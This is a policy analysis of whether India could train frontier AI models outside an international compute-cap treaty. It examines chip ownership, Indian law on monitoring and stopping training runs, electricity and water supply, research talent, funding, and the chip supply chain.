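Reliance's 44 megawatts are the simplest case because an Indian company will own the chips and plans to use them for its own services. L&T's and AM Intelligence's clusters will also be Indian-owned, but they have American customers. AM Intelligence has already sold its initial capacity to one, according to 张's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *印度AI公司订购9000台英伟达Vera Rubin，成为亚洲首批买家之一*. At Meta's site, Reliance will own the building and Meta will own the chips.

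Nvidia's cloud business, DGX Cloud, will use part of Yotta's first cluster under a four-year deal worth more than $1 billion, Ruchica S reports. At $3 to $5 per GPU-hour, $1 billion would rent between 5,700 and 9,500 GPUs for four years. That would leave Yotta roughly 11,000 to 15,000 to sell to others.

An Indian government that wanted to train a large model in early 2027 without using foreign-owned property or breaking a foreign customer's contract would therefore have two main options, Reliance's fleet of about 20,000 GPUs and the rest of Yotta's cluster. Together they would draw about 80 megawatts, compared with nearly 1,300 megawatts for the first stages announced for Google, Meta and OpenAI.

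Even those 80 megawatts belong to private companies, but the government could afford to rent them. At the same hourly rates, renting 20,000 GPUs for 90 days would cost $130 million to $220 million. A run on Reliance's fleet could use well over 10^26 FLOP, which is more than a hundred times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty and about a sixth of what a frontier run uses.

Yotta's planned orders would greatly enlarge this pool, since Yotta would own the chips. But a company borrowing billions of dollars for hardware that loses value quickly will usually want customers signed up first, and most customers who can sign contracts of that size are American. Unless the Indian government or a large Indian company becomes the main customer, the new chips, like L&T's, will probably be in India but promised to someone else.

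Legal and practical obstacles would limit what the government gained by seizing foreign chips. Under Article 300A of the Constitution, the state may take property only with the authority of a law, so the government would need a statute that clearly covered the chips. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets it take temporary possession of telecom networks in a public emergency, but that power does not clearly cover a data centre full of GPUs. The owner could also lock its software remotely and withdraw its engineers. Nvidia would presumably stop supplying parts and updates, and India would find it harder to buy more chips.

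Reliance will run the power, cooling and network at Meta's site. An Indian company that controls the electricity can stop a foreign tenant's training run in minutes, but it could not take the tenant's place and continue the run by itself.

### Foreign developers training in India

Foreign developers could also rent chips in India to escape limits at home, even if India trained no models of its own. Their engineers could control the training runs over the internet without moving there.

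Indian companies already sell computing to customers abroad, and some advertise India as an easier place to operate. Mahesh Kolli, Greenko's founder, said that India could offer American companies AI computing with fewer operating constraints, according to 张. Kolli was probably talking about land, power and permits, since no training cap exists, but the same offer would suit a developer trying to avoid a cap. The Indian government encourages these foreign sales. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services sold abroad from Indian data centres, and in October it moved towards letting the Mission's suppliers sell capacity overseas.

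The Chennai cluster shows how little capacity is needed to exceed a low cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 B300s perform about 10^19 operations a second. They would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly four months, and one of 10^27 FLOP over three years.

Large American developers are the least likely to take this route. Meta and Google would remain subject to American law wherever they trained, and the United States has long applied its sanctions to what American companies do abroad. If the United States joined an agreement, it would surely forbid them to carry out training in Jamnagar that was banned in Texas. It could also attach conditions to the chips through export licences. Indian sites with American owners would then be less useful for forbidden training, whatever their size.

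Smaller customers are more plausible, such as a group of researchers who leave a member state and start a company in India or another country outside the agreement. A developer might also conceal its identity by renting through a reseller. L&T's customer is Together AI, which has customers of its own, so L&T may not know who is using the chips.

A large run would still be hard to disguise from the operator. It keeps every chip busy for weeks, whereas use of a finished model rises and falls over the day. The company supplying the power could see the difference on a meter. Smaller runs, of a few hundred chips for a few months, would be much easier to hide among ordinary customers' workloads.

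### What Indian law lets the government see and stop

No Indian law limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to declare one. If India stayed outside an agreement and did nothing further, a foreign developer's run there would be legal.

The government could find out a good deal about a frontier run in a private data centre. In 2022 CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued directions under the Information Technology Act that require data centres and cloud companies to record their customers' names, addresses, ownership and reasons for hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. CERT-In can also demand information from the companies. The records would not show how many FLOP a customer had used, and a customer could give a vague reason, but officials would know whom to ask.

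Section 69 of the same Act goes further, allowing the government to order the monitoring or decryption of information on a computer for reasons that include defence, state security and friendly relations with foreign states. Whoever is in charge of the computer must help or face up to seven years in prison. A US complaint about a training run in Chennai could plausibly justify such an order. But the operator might be unable to decrypt a customer's files if only the customer held the keys.

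The government's power to stop a run is weaker. Section 69A of the Act allows it to block public access to information online, which might keep a finished model from Indian users but would not halt its training. The government could intervene earlier through trade law. In 2023 India began requiring importers of servers to obtain authorisation, and similar controls could keep new chips from a suspect site, though they would not affect chips already installed.

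In practice, a government request might be enough to stop a training run. Reliance, L&T and Adani depend on the central and state governments for land, permits and contracts, and few of their executives would defend one customer's run against the Prime Minister's Office. A foreign cloud company with its own building and lawyers would have more room to resist. India would need a new law to stop runs reliably and to give other countries a promise they could check.

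## Can the electricity grid supply it?

India generates far more electricity than a frontier run would need. A run of 10^27 FLOP would draw 300 to 350 megawatts, about 0.13 per cent of the country's record demand. Bringing that much power to one site around the clock is harder, and could take longer than building the data centre. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay an Indian run than to prevent it, at least at the scale of 2026.

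Officials disagree about how serious the problem is. The secretary of MeitY, its most senior civil servant, told a parliamentary committee that India's data centres consumed 1,020 megawatts, that the figure would double within two years, and that nobody had yet planned where the electricity would come from, according to ThePrint. But Ghanshyam Prasad, who chairs the Central Electricity Authority, the government's power planning body, said in October 2026 that planners had already allowed for growth from under 2 gigawatts (GW) to between 24 and 26 GW, according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026) ("2426" in the headline should read "24–26").

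### How much electricity India has

India had about 560 GW of generating capacity in October 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's installed power capacity rises to 560 GW* (2026). That is twice the record demand of 270.8 GW, set on 21 May. But nearly 175 GW of the capacity is solar, which produces nothing after dark. Coal then supplies most of the power. In the evening peak it has supplied as much as 188.8 GW out of 251.4 GW, according to the Ministry of Power's *Rising Electricity Demand* (2026).

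Over the whole of 2025–26, India's electricity supply fell short by only 0.5 terawatt-hours out of 1,707, or 0.03 per cent. The shortfall in April to June 2026 alone was larger. In September a weak monsoon cut hydropower, and night-time shortages reached 7.7 GW, according to Mehta's *India's Power Shortage Surpasses Summer Levels As Weak Monsoon Hits Hydropower*. A frontier training run would have added less than 5 per cent to that gap, but ministers would have had to explain why it kept running while households lost power.

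Forecasts of how much power data centres will need vary widely. In March 2026 the government expected them to need 13.56 GW by 2031–32 (Millennium Post, *Power demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32*). By July it expected AI data centres to add 26.3 GW of demand by the same year, and national peak demand to pass 380 GW (S&P Global, *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers*, 2026). The higher figure comes from projects that companies have proposed to state authorities (btw.media), and companies often propose more than they build.

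Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, expects much less. He told reporters that data centres' share of India's electricity use might rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent over the next decade, according to Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). The government projects total demand of 3,365 terawatt-hours in 2035–36, and 2 per cent of that is equivalent to a constant draw of 7.7 GW. Even this low forecast is more than 20 times what a frontier run draws. If the grid can serve the data centres that officials already expect, it can also serve a frontier run.

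### Connecting one site

A site of several hundred megawatts needs its own high-voltage substation, with a spare transformer and a second line so that one fault does not shut it down. It also needs firm power, meaning electricity available at every hour. A 1 GW site would use about as much electricity as all of India's present data centres combined. Das's *Unusual peak* reports that demand in Gujarat peaked at 23 GW in the third quarter of 2026. A 1 GW site there would add more than 4 per cent to that peak at a single point on the grid.

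Indian industry has powered very large sites before. Vedanta's aluminium smelter at Jharsuguda in Odisha draws more than 2 GW around the clock, mostly from coal plants that the company built for it. But those plants took years to build, and a data centre that relies on the grid instead may have to wait for a transmission line.

Developers can sometimes finish a solar or wind farm within two years, but a new transmission line takes at least three, according to AsiaOne's *India's power demand is surging* (2026). Over the past five years India has built only about 80 per cent of the transmission it planned. One major line, from the Khavda solar parks in Gujarat to Nagpur in central India, will cost Rs 24,819 crore and is due in May 2029.

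Delays arise partly because many landowners reject the compensation that states offer for towers and cables on their land. The power ministry has issued three sets of guidelines on such compensation since June 2024. A site beside an existing substation with spare capacity could avoid most of this delay. The ministry's list of upcoming data centres for the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, includes 700 megawatts in Mumbai by 2027–28, but 200 megawatts in Greater Noida only by 2031–32.

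The shortage of lines also wastes power. Grid operators have to order solar plants to cut their output (curtailment) when the lines are full or when coal plants cannot reduce theirs quickly enough. AsiaOne reports that India lost nearly 11 terawatt-hours of solar power this way in 15 months. That averages about 1 GW. A data centre in Gujarat or Rajasthan, which together have about half of India's solar capacity, could use some of this power without waiting for long-distance lines to other regions, but it would need another supply at night.

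State distribution companies are another obstacle. In 2024–25 they lost 15 per cent of the electricity they handled to faults, theft and unpaid bills, down from 23 per cent in 2013–14. They usually charge industry high prices to subsidise farmers and households, so they lose money when a large customer buys elsewhere. Regulators let them impose surcharges on customers who leave, which can cancel much of the saving from switching.

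State governments also control land, water and many permits. Deccan Chronicle's *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* (2026) argues that India lacks a single national framework for data centres' effects on energy, water and the grid. The lack of a framework makes approvals unpredictable, but lets states that want data centres move fast. Several states offer tax exemptions and a single office for all permits.

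A short power cut would not ruin a training run, because engineers regularly save the model's state and can restart from the last copy. But the chips would sit idle, and at $1.50 per GPU-hour, 290,000 H100-equivalents cost $435,000 an hour whether or not they are working. Powering them would cost about $18,000 an hour at the May 2026 price of Rs 4.8 per kilowatt-hour on India's day-ahead exchange. A developer could pay ten times that price for backup power and still spend less than the idle chips would cost.

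### Heat and water

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water, typically 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 1 GW site would use about 43 million litres a day, enough for some 320,000 people at India's urban planning norm of 135 litres each. In inland cities such as Hyderabad and Bengaluru, which already run short of water in dry years, this demand could turn residents and state officials against a project.

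A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that data centre operators were adopting liquid cooling and other methods that use less water, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. Sealed systems that release heat through large radiators use very little water, but they need more electricity, especially on hot days, when the grid is under the most strain. The town of Banda in Uttar Pradesh reached 48.3°C in May 2026.

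Operators on the coast can use desalinated seawater for cooling, and Constantin reports that Meta's building at Jamnagar will do so. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so 43 million litres a day would need only about 6 megawatts, or 0.6 per cent of the site's power. The need for water is therefore a reason to build on the coast, but it should not stop a frontier training run.

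### A 1 GW site on solar power

Suppose a developer wanted to avoid the grid altogether and run a 1 GW site on solar power. The site would use:

1 GW × 24 hours = 24 GWh a day

In sunny parts of India, panels produce about 25 per cent of their rated output when averaged over day and night, a share called the capacity factor. The developer would need:

24 GWh ÷ (24 hours × 0.25) = 4 GW of panels

The panels could run the site directly for about nine hours a day. Batteries would have to cover the rest:

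1 GW × 15 hours = 15 GWh of storage

At 2025 prices, large solar farms in India cost roughly Rs 4–5 crore per megawatt and installed batteries Rs 1–1.4 crore per megawatt-hour. The panels would cost Rs 16,000–20,000 crore and the batteries Rs 15,000–21,000 crore, or $3.4 billion to $4.5 billion together. Battery prices have been falling quickly, and the power ministry found that a subsidy budget meant for 4 GWh could support 13.8 GWh. Solar costs may have risen, because developers ran short of cells in 2026.

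That is a lot for a power supply, but not compared with the cost of an AI data centre. A site with Colossus 2's proportions that drew 1 GW in total would cost between $27 billion and $32 billion, so the solar farm and batteries would add 11 to 17 per cent.

The panels would be easy to find. India installed 38.5 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026 (Mercer, *India Solar Installations Hit a Record 38.5 GW in Nine Months*, 2026), so 4 GW is about what the industry installs in a month. The batteries are a bigger problem. In June 2026 India had 42.5 GWh of battery storage under construction, and one site would need more than a third of that amount in addition. Most of those batteries hold less than three hours' output because they are meant to cover the evening peak, not a whole night. China also makes most of the world's battery cells, and could refuse to sell them to India if China belonged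 to the agreement and India did not.

The calculation is also for an average day. Batteries lose a tenth or more of the energy they store, and monsoon clouds can cut solar output for weeks. Wind would help, since it blows hardest in those months, but a site with no other supply would still need many more panels or have to pause often. A grid connection for the worst days would be much cheaper. AsiaOne reports that a study from the University of California, Berkeley, found that renewable power with batteries could come close to the reliability of conventional plants in India for less than the price of new coal power.

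### Other ways round the grid

A company can also build a captive plant, which it at least partly owns and mainly uses itself. Captive users avoid most surcharges and have some protection in a shortage. In September 2026 the power ministry used emergency powers to order 112 captive coal plants to run at maximum output until the end of the year. It let the owners meet their own needs first and told them to sell the surplus, according to Prokerala's *Govt directs captive coal-based power plants to run at full available capacity* (2026). A data centre with its own plant would therefore have kept the electricity it needed.

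Buying directly from a generator is quicker if the plant already exists or is nearly ready. Mercer reports that some large solar projects are late because nobody has signed a contract to buy their output, so a well-funded data centre operator could probably find a seller. The power would still travel over public lines, and the central government is withdrawing a discount on the charge for using them. Solar and wind farms that open after June 2028 will generally pay the full charge.

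A new coal plant ordered now would probably not run before 2031. But companies had 47.5 GW of coal and similar plants under construction in mid-2026, and a large customer might secure output from one due in the next two or three years. Fuel supply is a weakness, because 85 plants had less than a quarter of the coal they were supposed to keep in stock on 1 October (Sivalingam, *Quarterly energy snapshot for India*, 2026).

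Gas would be faster but much more expensive. India has roughly 20 GW of gas plants, many of them idle because fuel is too expensive. Imported gas cost about $21 per million British thermal units (Btu) in July 2026, according to S&P Global. An efficient plant needs about 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, so fuel alone would cost nearly Rs 14 per kilowatt-hour, almost three times the price on the power exchange. For a 100-day frontier run at 350 megawatts, the gas would cost about $125 million, far less than the rent for the chips.

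New nuclear power will not matter for several years. The SHANTI Act, which Parliament passed in December 2025, lets private companies build and operate reactors, a business previously reserved for the state. India had 8.78 GW of nuclear capacity in March 2026, and the ministry expects another 8 GW by 2031–32, all from reactors already under construction. Recent Indian reactors have taken more than a decade to build, so a private one is unlikely before the mid-2030s, even with the foreign fuel and technology that India has been able to buy since 2008.

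The government could probably direct enough power to a training run if it treated the run as a national priority and a transmission line to the site existed. The emergency powers it used on captive plants also cover ordinary power stations, and it used them to keep Tata Power's 4,150-megawatt coal plant at Mundra, in Gujarat, running at full capacity until the end of September. That plant alone produces more than ten times what a frontier run needs.

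### The scale at which power becomes a ceiling

The table scales the estimate for a 2026 frontier run up and down, assuming 100 days of training on present chips.

| Training compute | Power for the whole site | Share of India's record peak | Likely effect of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 0.3 MW | Negligible | None |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30–35 MW | 0.01% | A small cost |
| 10^27 FLOP | 300–350 MW | 0.13% | A delay of up to three years or so, and some extra cost |
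| 10^28 FLOP | 3–3.5 GW | 1.2% | A ceiling until the early 2030s |

For a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the delay in getting power depends mostly on the site. Next to a strong substation, power might be ready before the building is. Elsewhere, waiting for a power line could add a year or more to the two years of construction.

If recent trends continue, frontier training runs could reach 10^28 FLOP by about mid-2028. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, and a developer could split such a run between sites, but India would still struggle to deliver 2 or 3 GW of firm power to one campus by then. An agreement that froze the frontier at its 2026 level would remove this problem by giving India's grid time to catch up.

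For now, the wait for GPUs is a tighter constraint than electricity. Business Standard treated power mainly as a future problem, because larger companies could later take up the supply.

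## Does India have the people, models and money?

A few Indian teams can train a competent mid-sized model from scratch. The largest such model with published training figures used less than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. Money is a bigger obstacle than skill, because the largest public fund under discussion would pay for about one frontier run and almost none of the experiments that precede it. The shortage of experts may be easier to fix, since many Indian AI researchers work abroad and could return.

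### Engineers, researchers and people who have trained large models

India's IT industry employs 6 million people and earns $300 billion a year, according to figures Vaishnaw gave Parliament in July (ANI, *India Identifies 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Most of these people build or maintain business software. A training project could use many of them to prepare data, run storage systems and monitor machines. But it also needs people who can work out why a model has stopped improving halfway through a run, and ordinary software work doesn't teach that.

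India has relatively few AI researchers, and most of the best ones leave. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. About 5 per cent had taken their first degree in India, and only about a fifth of those, or 1 per cent of the total, still worked there. The share who stayed had risen since 2019, when nearly all the Indian graduates had gone abroad. But Stanford's AI Index, using LinkedIn profiles, still found a net outflow of AI workers from India in 2024, of about 1.5 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members.

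Some Indians who leave do come back. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked for American startups before returning. His co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, took a doctorate in Zurich and later worked at Microsoft Research in Bengaluru. More may return because in September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, most of which go to Indians.

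Kumar's career also shows what India gains from foreign research offices. Microsoft has had a laboratory in Bengaluru since 2005, and Google DeepMind has a team there. These offices give researchers a reason to stay in India, and some of those researchers later start companies. The offices also compete with those companies for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened Indian offices more recently, mainly to work with customers and partners.

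The government is trying to train more people. It has awarded 686 fellowships to undergraduate, postgraduate and doctoral students, and more than 2.65 million people have completed its introductory AI course. Only the fellowships are likely to produce researchers, and that will take years. Officials also cite India's third place in Stanford's ranking of national AI "vibrancy", according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The ranking combines many measures, including research papers, hiring and investment, so a large country can do well in it without training a large model.

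India probably has no more than a few hundred people who have run very large training jobs, since most of them work at Sarvam, BharatGen (a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay) or a few smaller startups. Nobody publishes a count, but a few hundred may be enough for one serious project. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors to DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best downloadable models when it came out.

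### What Indian teams have built

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three models in the table are all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so cost much less to train than their full size suggests. Their developers trained all three from scratch, whereas an earlier Sarvam model, Sarvam M, was built on a model from the French company Mistral.

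| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The token counts come from Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*. All three models were trained on H100s. BharatGen's run lasted 24 days, which implies about 400 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, or 800 at 20 per cent.

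The last column is an estimate. Developers often don't report their training compute, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes, so analysts work it out from a model's size and data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* gives the number of active parameters for the 105B model as 10.3 billion, so:

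6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

A frontier run of 10^27 FLOP is about 1,350 times larger, and Grok 4's was nearly 700 times larger. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers on practice tasks. Even if that stage doubled the total compute, the frontier run would still be almost 700 times larger.

The training compute for Sarvam's largest model is also just below 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs. India has therefore not clearly exceeded even that very low cap.

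Sarvam's next model would almost certainly exceed it. In July 2026 the company announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it expected to release within six months (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). Sarvam is training it from scratch in India and wants it to compete in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. Kimi K2, a Chinese model of about that size from 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A similar run would take about three weeks on Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, but a frontier run uses more than 300 times as much compute.

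The IndiaAI Mission released two more models in November 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). ZenteiQ's Dhīr comes in versions of 2 billion and 5 billion parameters that can run offline on a phone. Even if the larger version was trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have used only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Soket's EKA-1 covers 22 Indian languages and is aimed at banking and cybersecurity. The announcement didn't give its size, training data or test results. When the government selected Soket in 2025, the plan was for a model of 120 billion parameters, slightly larger than Sarvam's.

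### How good the models are

In Sarvam's own comparisons, the 105B model performed about as well as good models from mid-2025. It scored 78.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.4 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 81.0 for a version of DeepSeek's R1. It was weaker at programming, scoring 45 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 66.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

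Sarvam's models did less well in outside testing by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and combines a range of tests into a single Intelligence Index. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports scores of 18 and 12, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had led the same generation of the index with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Downloadable models of about the same size as Sarvam 105B also scored higher, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 33 and the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air at 23.

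The gap was widest on long programming tasks. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 per cent of a hard set of command-line tasks, compared with 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. The Sarvam models also tended to guess when they did not know a fact. These are serious weaknesses for AI research, which consists largely of long programming tasks.

Sarvam does much better where it has concentrated its effort. In its own tests across 22 Indian languages, judged by Google's Gemini 3, the 105B model won about 90 per cent of comparisons with other models. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that an updated version from November 2026 averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). The updated version also costs less than a fifth as much to use as the Google model. But Sarvam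 places it in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models, so the result is good evidence of efficient engineering but not of being near the frontier.

### Running a much larger job

It is harder to say whether these teams could manage a run a thousand times larger. According to Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long training runs, and the company had trouble getting its software to keep thousands of GPUs busy. With Nvidia's help, it reached "near-linear" scaling on more than 4,096 H100s, meaning that twice as many chips did almost twice as much work. Nvidia is advertising its own products, but Sarvam's finished models support the main point.

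Sarvam's progress probably took a lot of compute beyond the main training run of its 105B model. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run would have taken about 515,000 GPU-hours, or five days on the 4,096 chips, which is about 3 per cent of the 18 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's reported allocation. Denain and Wu's estimates for other companies' final runs range from 10 to 23 per cent of research compute. The rest of Sarvam's allocation presumably went on experiments, other models, reinforcement learning and failed runs, but the chips may have run well below 40 per cent utilisation, or Sarvam may not have used the whole allocation.

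Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 4,096 GPUs would stop about twice a day, and a frontier run on 116,000 Blackwell GPUs about every 26 minutes. Engineers would need software that detects faults and restarts the job automatically, or the cluster would spend most of its time recovering.

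Nobody in India appears to have done this. The quickest way to learn would be to hire people who have. Sarvam has opened an office in San Francisco and appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, to advise on its frontier model. But experienced people are expensive. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages of $100 million or more. At that price, Sarvam's whole funding round might pay for three.

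An agreement could make it easier for India to recruit researchers. If members stopped large training runs, many researchers would lose the work they were trained for, and some of them would be Indians with family in India. If India still allowed such work, it could attract them for reasons other than pay. Members might try to prevent this, but controlling where people go is harder than controlling chip exports.

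### What the money would buy

Sarvam was raising $300 million in mid-2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. Free Press Journal reports that the first $234 million came from a group led by HCLTech, an Indian IT company, that includes the American firms Bessemer Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. The government's 1 to 2 per cent stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. It will get the stake through debentures, which here are debt that must later convert into shares.

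Such a small stake gives the government little formal control. Sarvam is also exposed to pressure from the US government because it has American investors, an office in San Francisco and Nvidia chips. If the United States joined an agreement and India did not, Sarvam would find it hard to train above the cap while keeping those ties.

The largest public proposal is a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of Rs 20,000 crore (about $2.2 billion), nearly twice the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. The table compares these sums with the costs of frontier training.

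| Item | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Sarvam's funding round | $300 million |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | $1.1 billion |
| Proposed national fund | $2.2 billion |
| Rent for one frontier run | $1–2.1 billion |
| Buying a cluster for one frontier run | Over $9 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

The fund could therefore rent enough compute for one frontier run, if anyone would rent it that many chips. But if final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of a developer's research compute, the whole programme would cost between $4 billion and $21 billion. India could save some of that by copying published methods. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, the fund would have lasted about three weeks.

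The fund might not go to frontier training. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports that in September 2026 KBS Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, asked the central government to reserve a share for Punjab. Sidhu wanted models for farming, water management and the Punjabi language. Such requests are reasonable, and other states will probably make them too, but a fund divided among states and purposes could not pay for a single very large training run. The government has also been slow to release the money it promised to the IndiaAI Mission.

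Private investors are unlikely to fill the gap soon. India invested about one-fiftieth as much in AI as the US, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026). Reliance is one of the few Indian companies that could pay for a frontier training run from its own profits, which are around $10 billion a year. But it would need to expect a return, and renting or licensing a foreign model is much cheaper.

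The Indian state could afford to spend more. A $9 billion cluster would cost about Rs 83,000 crore, or 1.5 per cent of the central government's annual budget of roughly Rs 53.5 lakh crore. That is a lot for one project whose chips would be outdated within a few years, and ministers would need a stronger reason to spend it than better chatbots in Indian languages. But countries have spent more on weapons they considered essential.

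### Could AI replace the missing experts?

AI systems can now do much of the engineering in a training project, including writing programs to clean data, adapting code to a new chip and searching the logs after a crash. A team of a hundred people might do work that needed several hundred in 2024. This should ease staffing constraints more for India than for the leading companies, because India has fewer experienced people.

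But AI is less useful for the knowledge that India most lacks. Companies publish little about what went wrong in their largest runs, so a model trained on public text won't have learned it. Testing new ideas also takes GPUs, so a developer with thousands of AI agents but few chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. The leading companies have more chips and earlier access to the best agents. AI assistance would therefore help India much more with exceeding a fixed cap than with catching up to a moving frontier.

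India might also lose access to the best agents, and the withdrawal of US models in June 2026 showed that it could. Sarvam's current work depends partly on foreign AI. For example, it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers for its Indian-language benchmark. Its training software is less vulnerable. Sarvam trained its models with Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM, according to a technical post by Nvidia. BharatGen also used NeMo. The code for both tools is public, so Indian teams could keep using their copies without Nvidia's permission, though they would lose its engineers' help.

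Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would replace much of what India lost. Willison (2026) reports in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026, one point behind Chinese models many times its size. Artificial Analysis revises the index, so this score may not be directly comparable with Sarvam's 18, but the gap is very large. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a single large GPU. No foreign government could switch off the several open-weight models that Kumar says Sarvam already runs for customers on GPUs it obtained without government support.

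The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones, and China would probably stop them from releasing more if it joined an agreement. India would then have to work with the models it had already downloaded.

That would still be a better starting point than anything an Indian team has trained from scratch. A developer outside an agreement could take an existing open-weight model and train it further for programming or scientific research. Exceeding the draft treaty's limit on such training would take a small team and at most about $200,000 in rent, so India's shortages of experts and money would not prevent it.

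## Could India get and keep the chips if it stayed outside?

If the United States and the other chipmaking states joined an agreement and India did not, they could cut off India's supply of new AI chips within days, and India could not make its own. But the chips already in the country would keep working for years. They would be enough to exceed a low compute cap, and perhaps to slowly reach the 2026 frontier if the members had stopped advancing it. If the United States also stayed outside, India could probably keep buying chips much as it does now.

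### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia designs its GPUs mainly in the United States, with American design software. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. It prints the finest circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC mounts the memory beside the processor in a single package. Other companies, most of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers. Programmers use the chips through Nvidia's CUDA software.

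| Step | Main suppliers | What India can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Many engineers, mostly at foreign companies |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Nothing comparable |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with ASML's machines (Netherlands) | Much older processes |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Packages ordinary memory at Micron's plant in Gujarat |
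| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Mostly simpler packaging |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | Assembles servers around imported GPUs |
| Software | Nvidia (US) | Uses and adapts foreign tools |

India is strongest in chip design. By the government's count, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there. They could probably design a respectable AI chip. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* recommends that India explore open hardware built on RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor follows. This would reduce the need for foreign design licences, but an Indian company would still need TSMC or Samsung to manufacture its chips.

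Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newest export controls, confirms that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips. Washington can therefore forbid TSMC from supplying them to a customer in India, whatever Taiwan's government decides.

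### What Semicon 2.0 could change

India's cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a second round of chip subsidies, on 15 July 2026. Its budget is Rs 1.27 lakh crore, or about $14 billion, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). TSMC alone spent about $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025.

Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The most advanced large plant India has approved is the Tata group's at Dholera, in Gujarat. It uses technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, and its smallest process is 28 nanometres. TSMC began making 28-nanometre chips in 2011. Nvidia's H100 uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which dates from 2020, and Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process.

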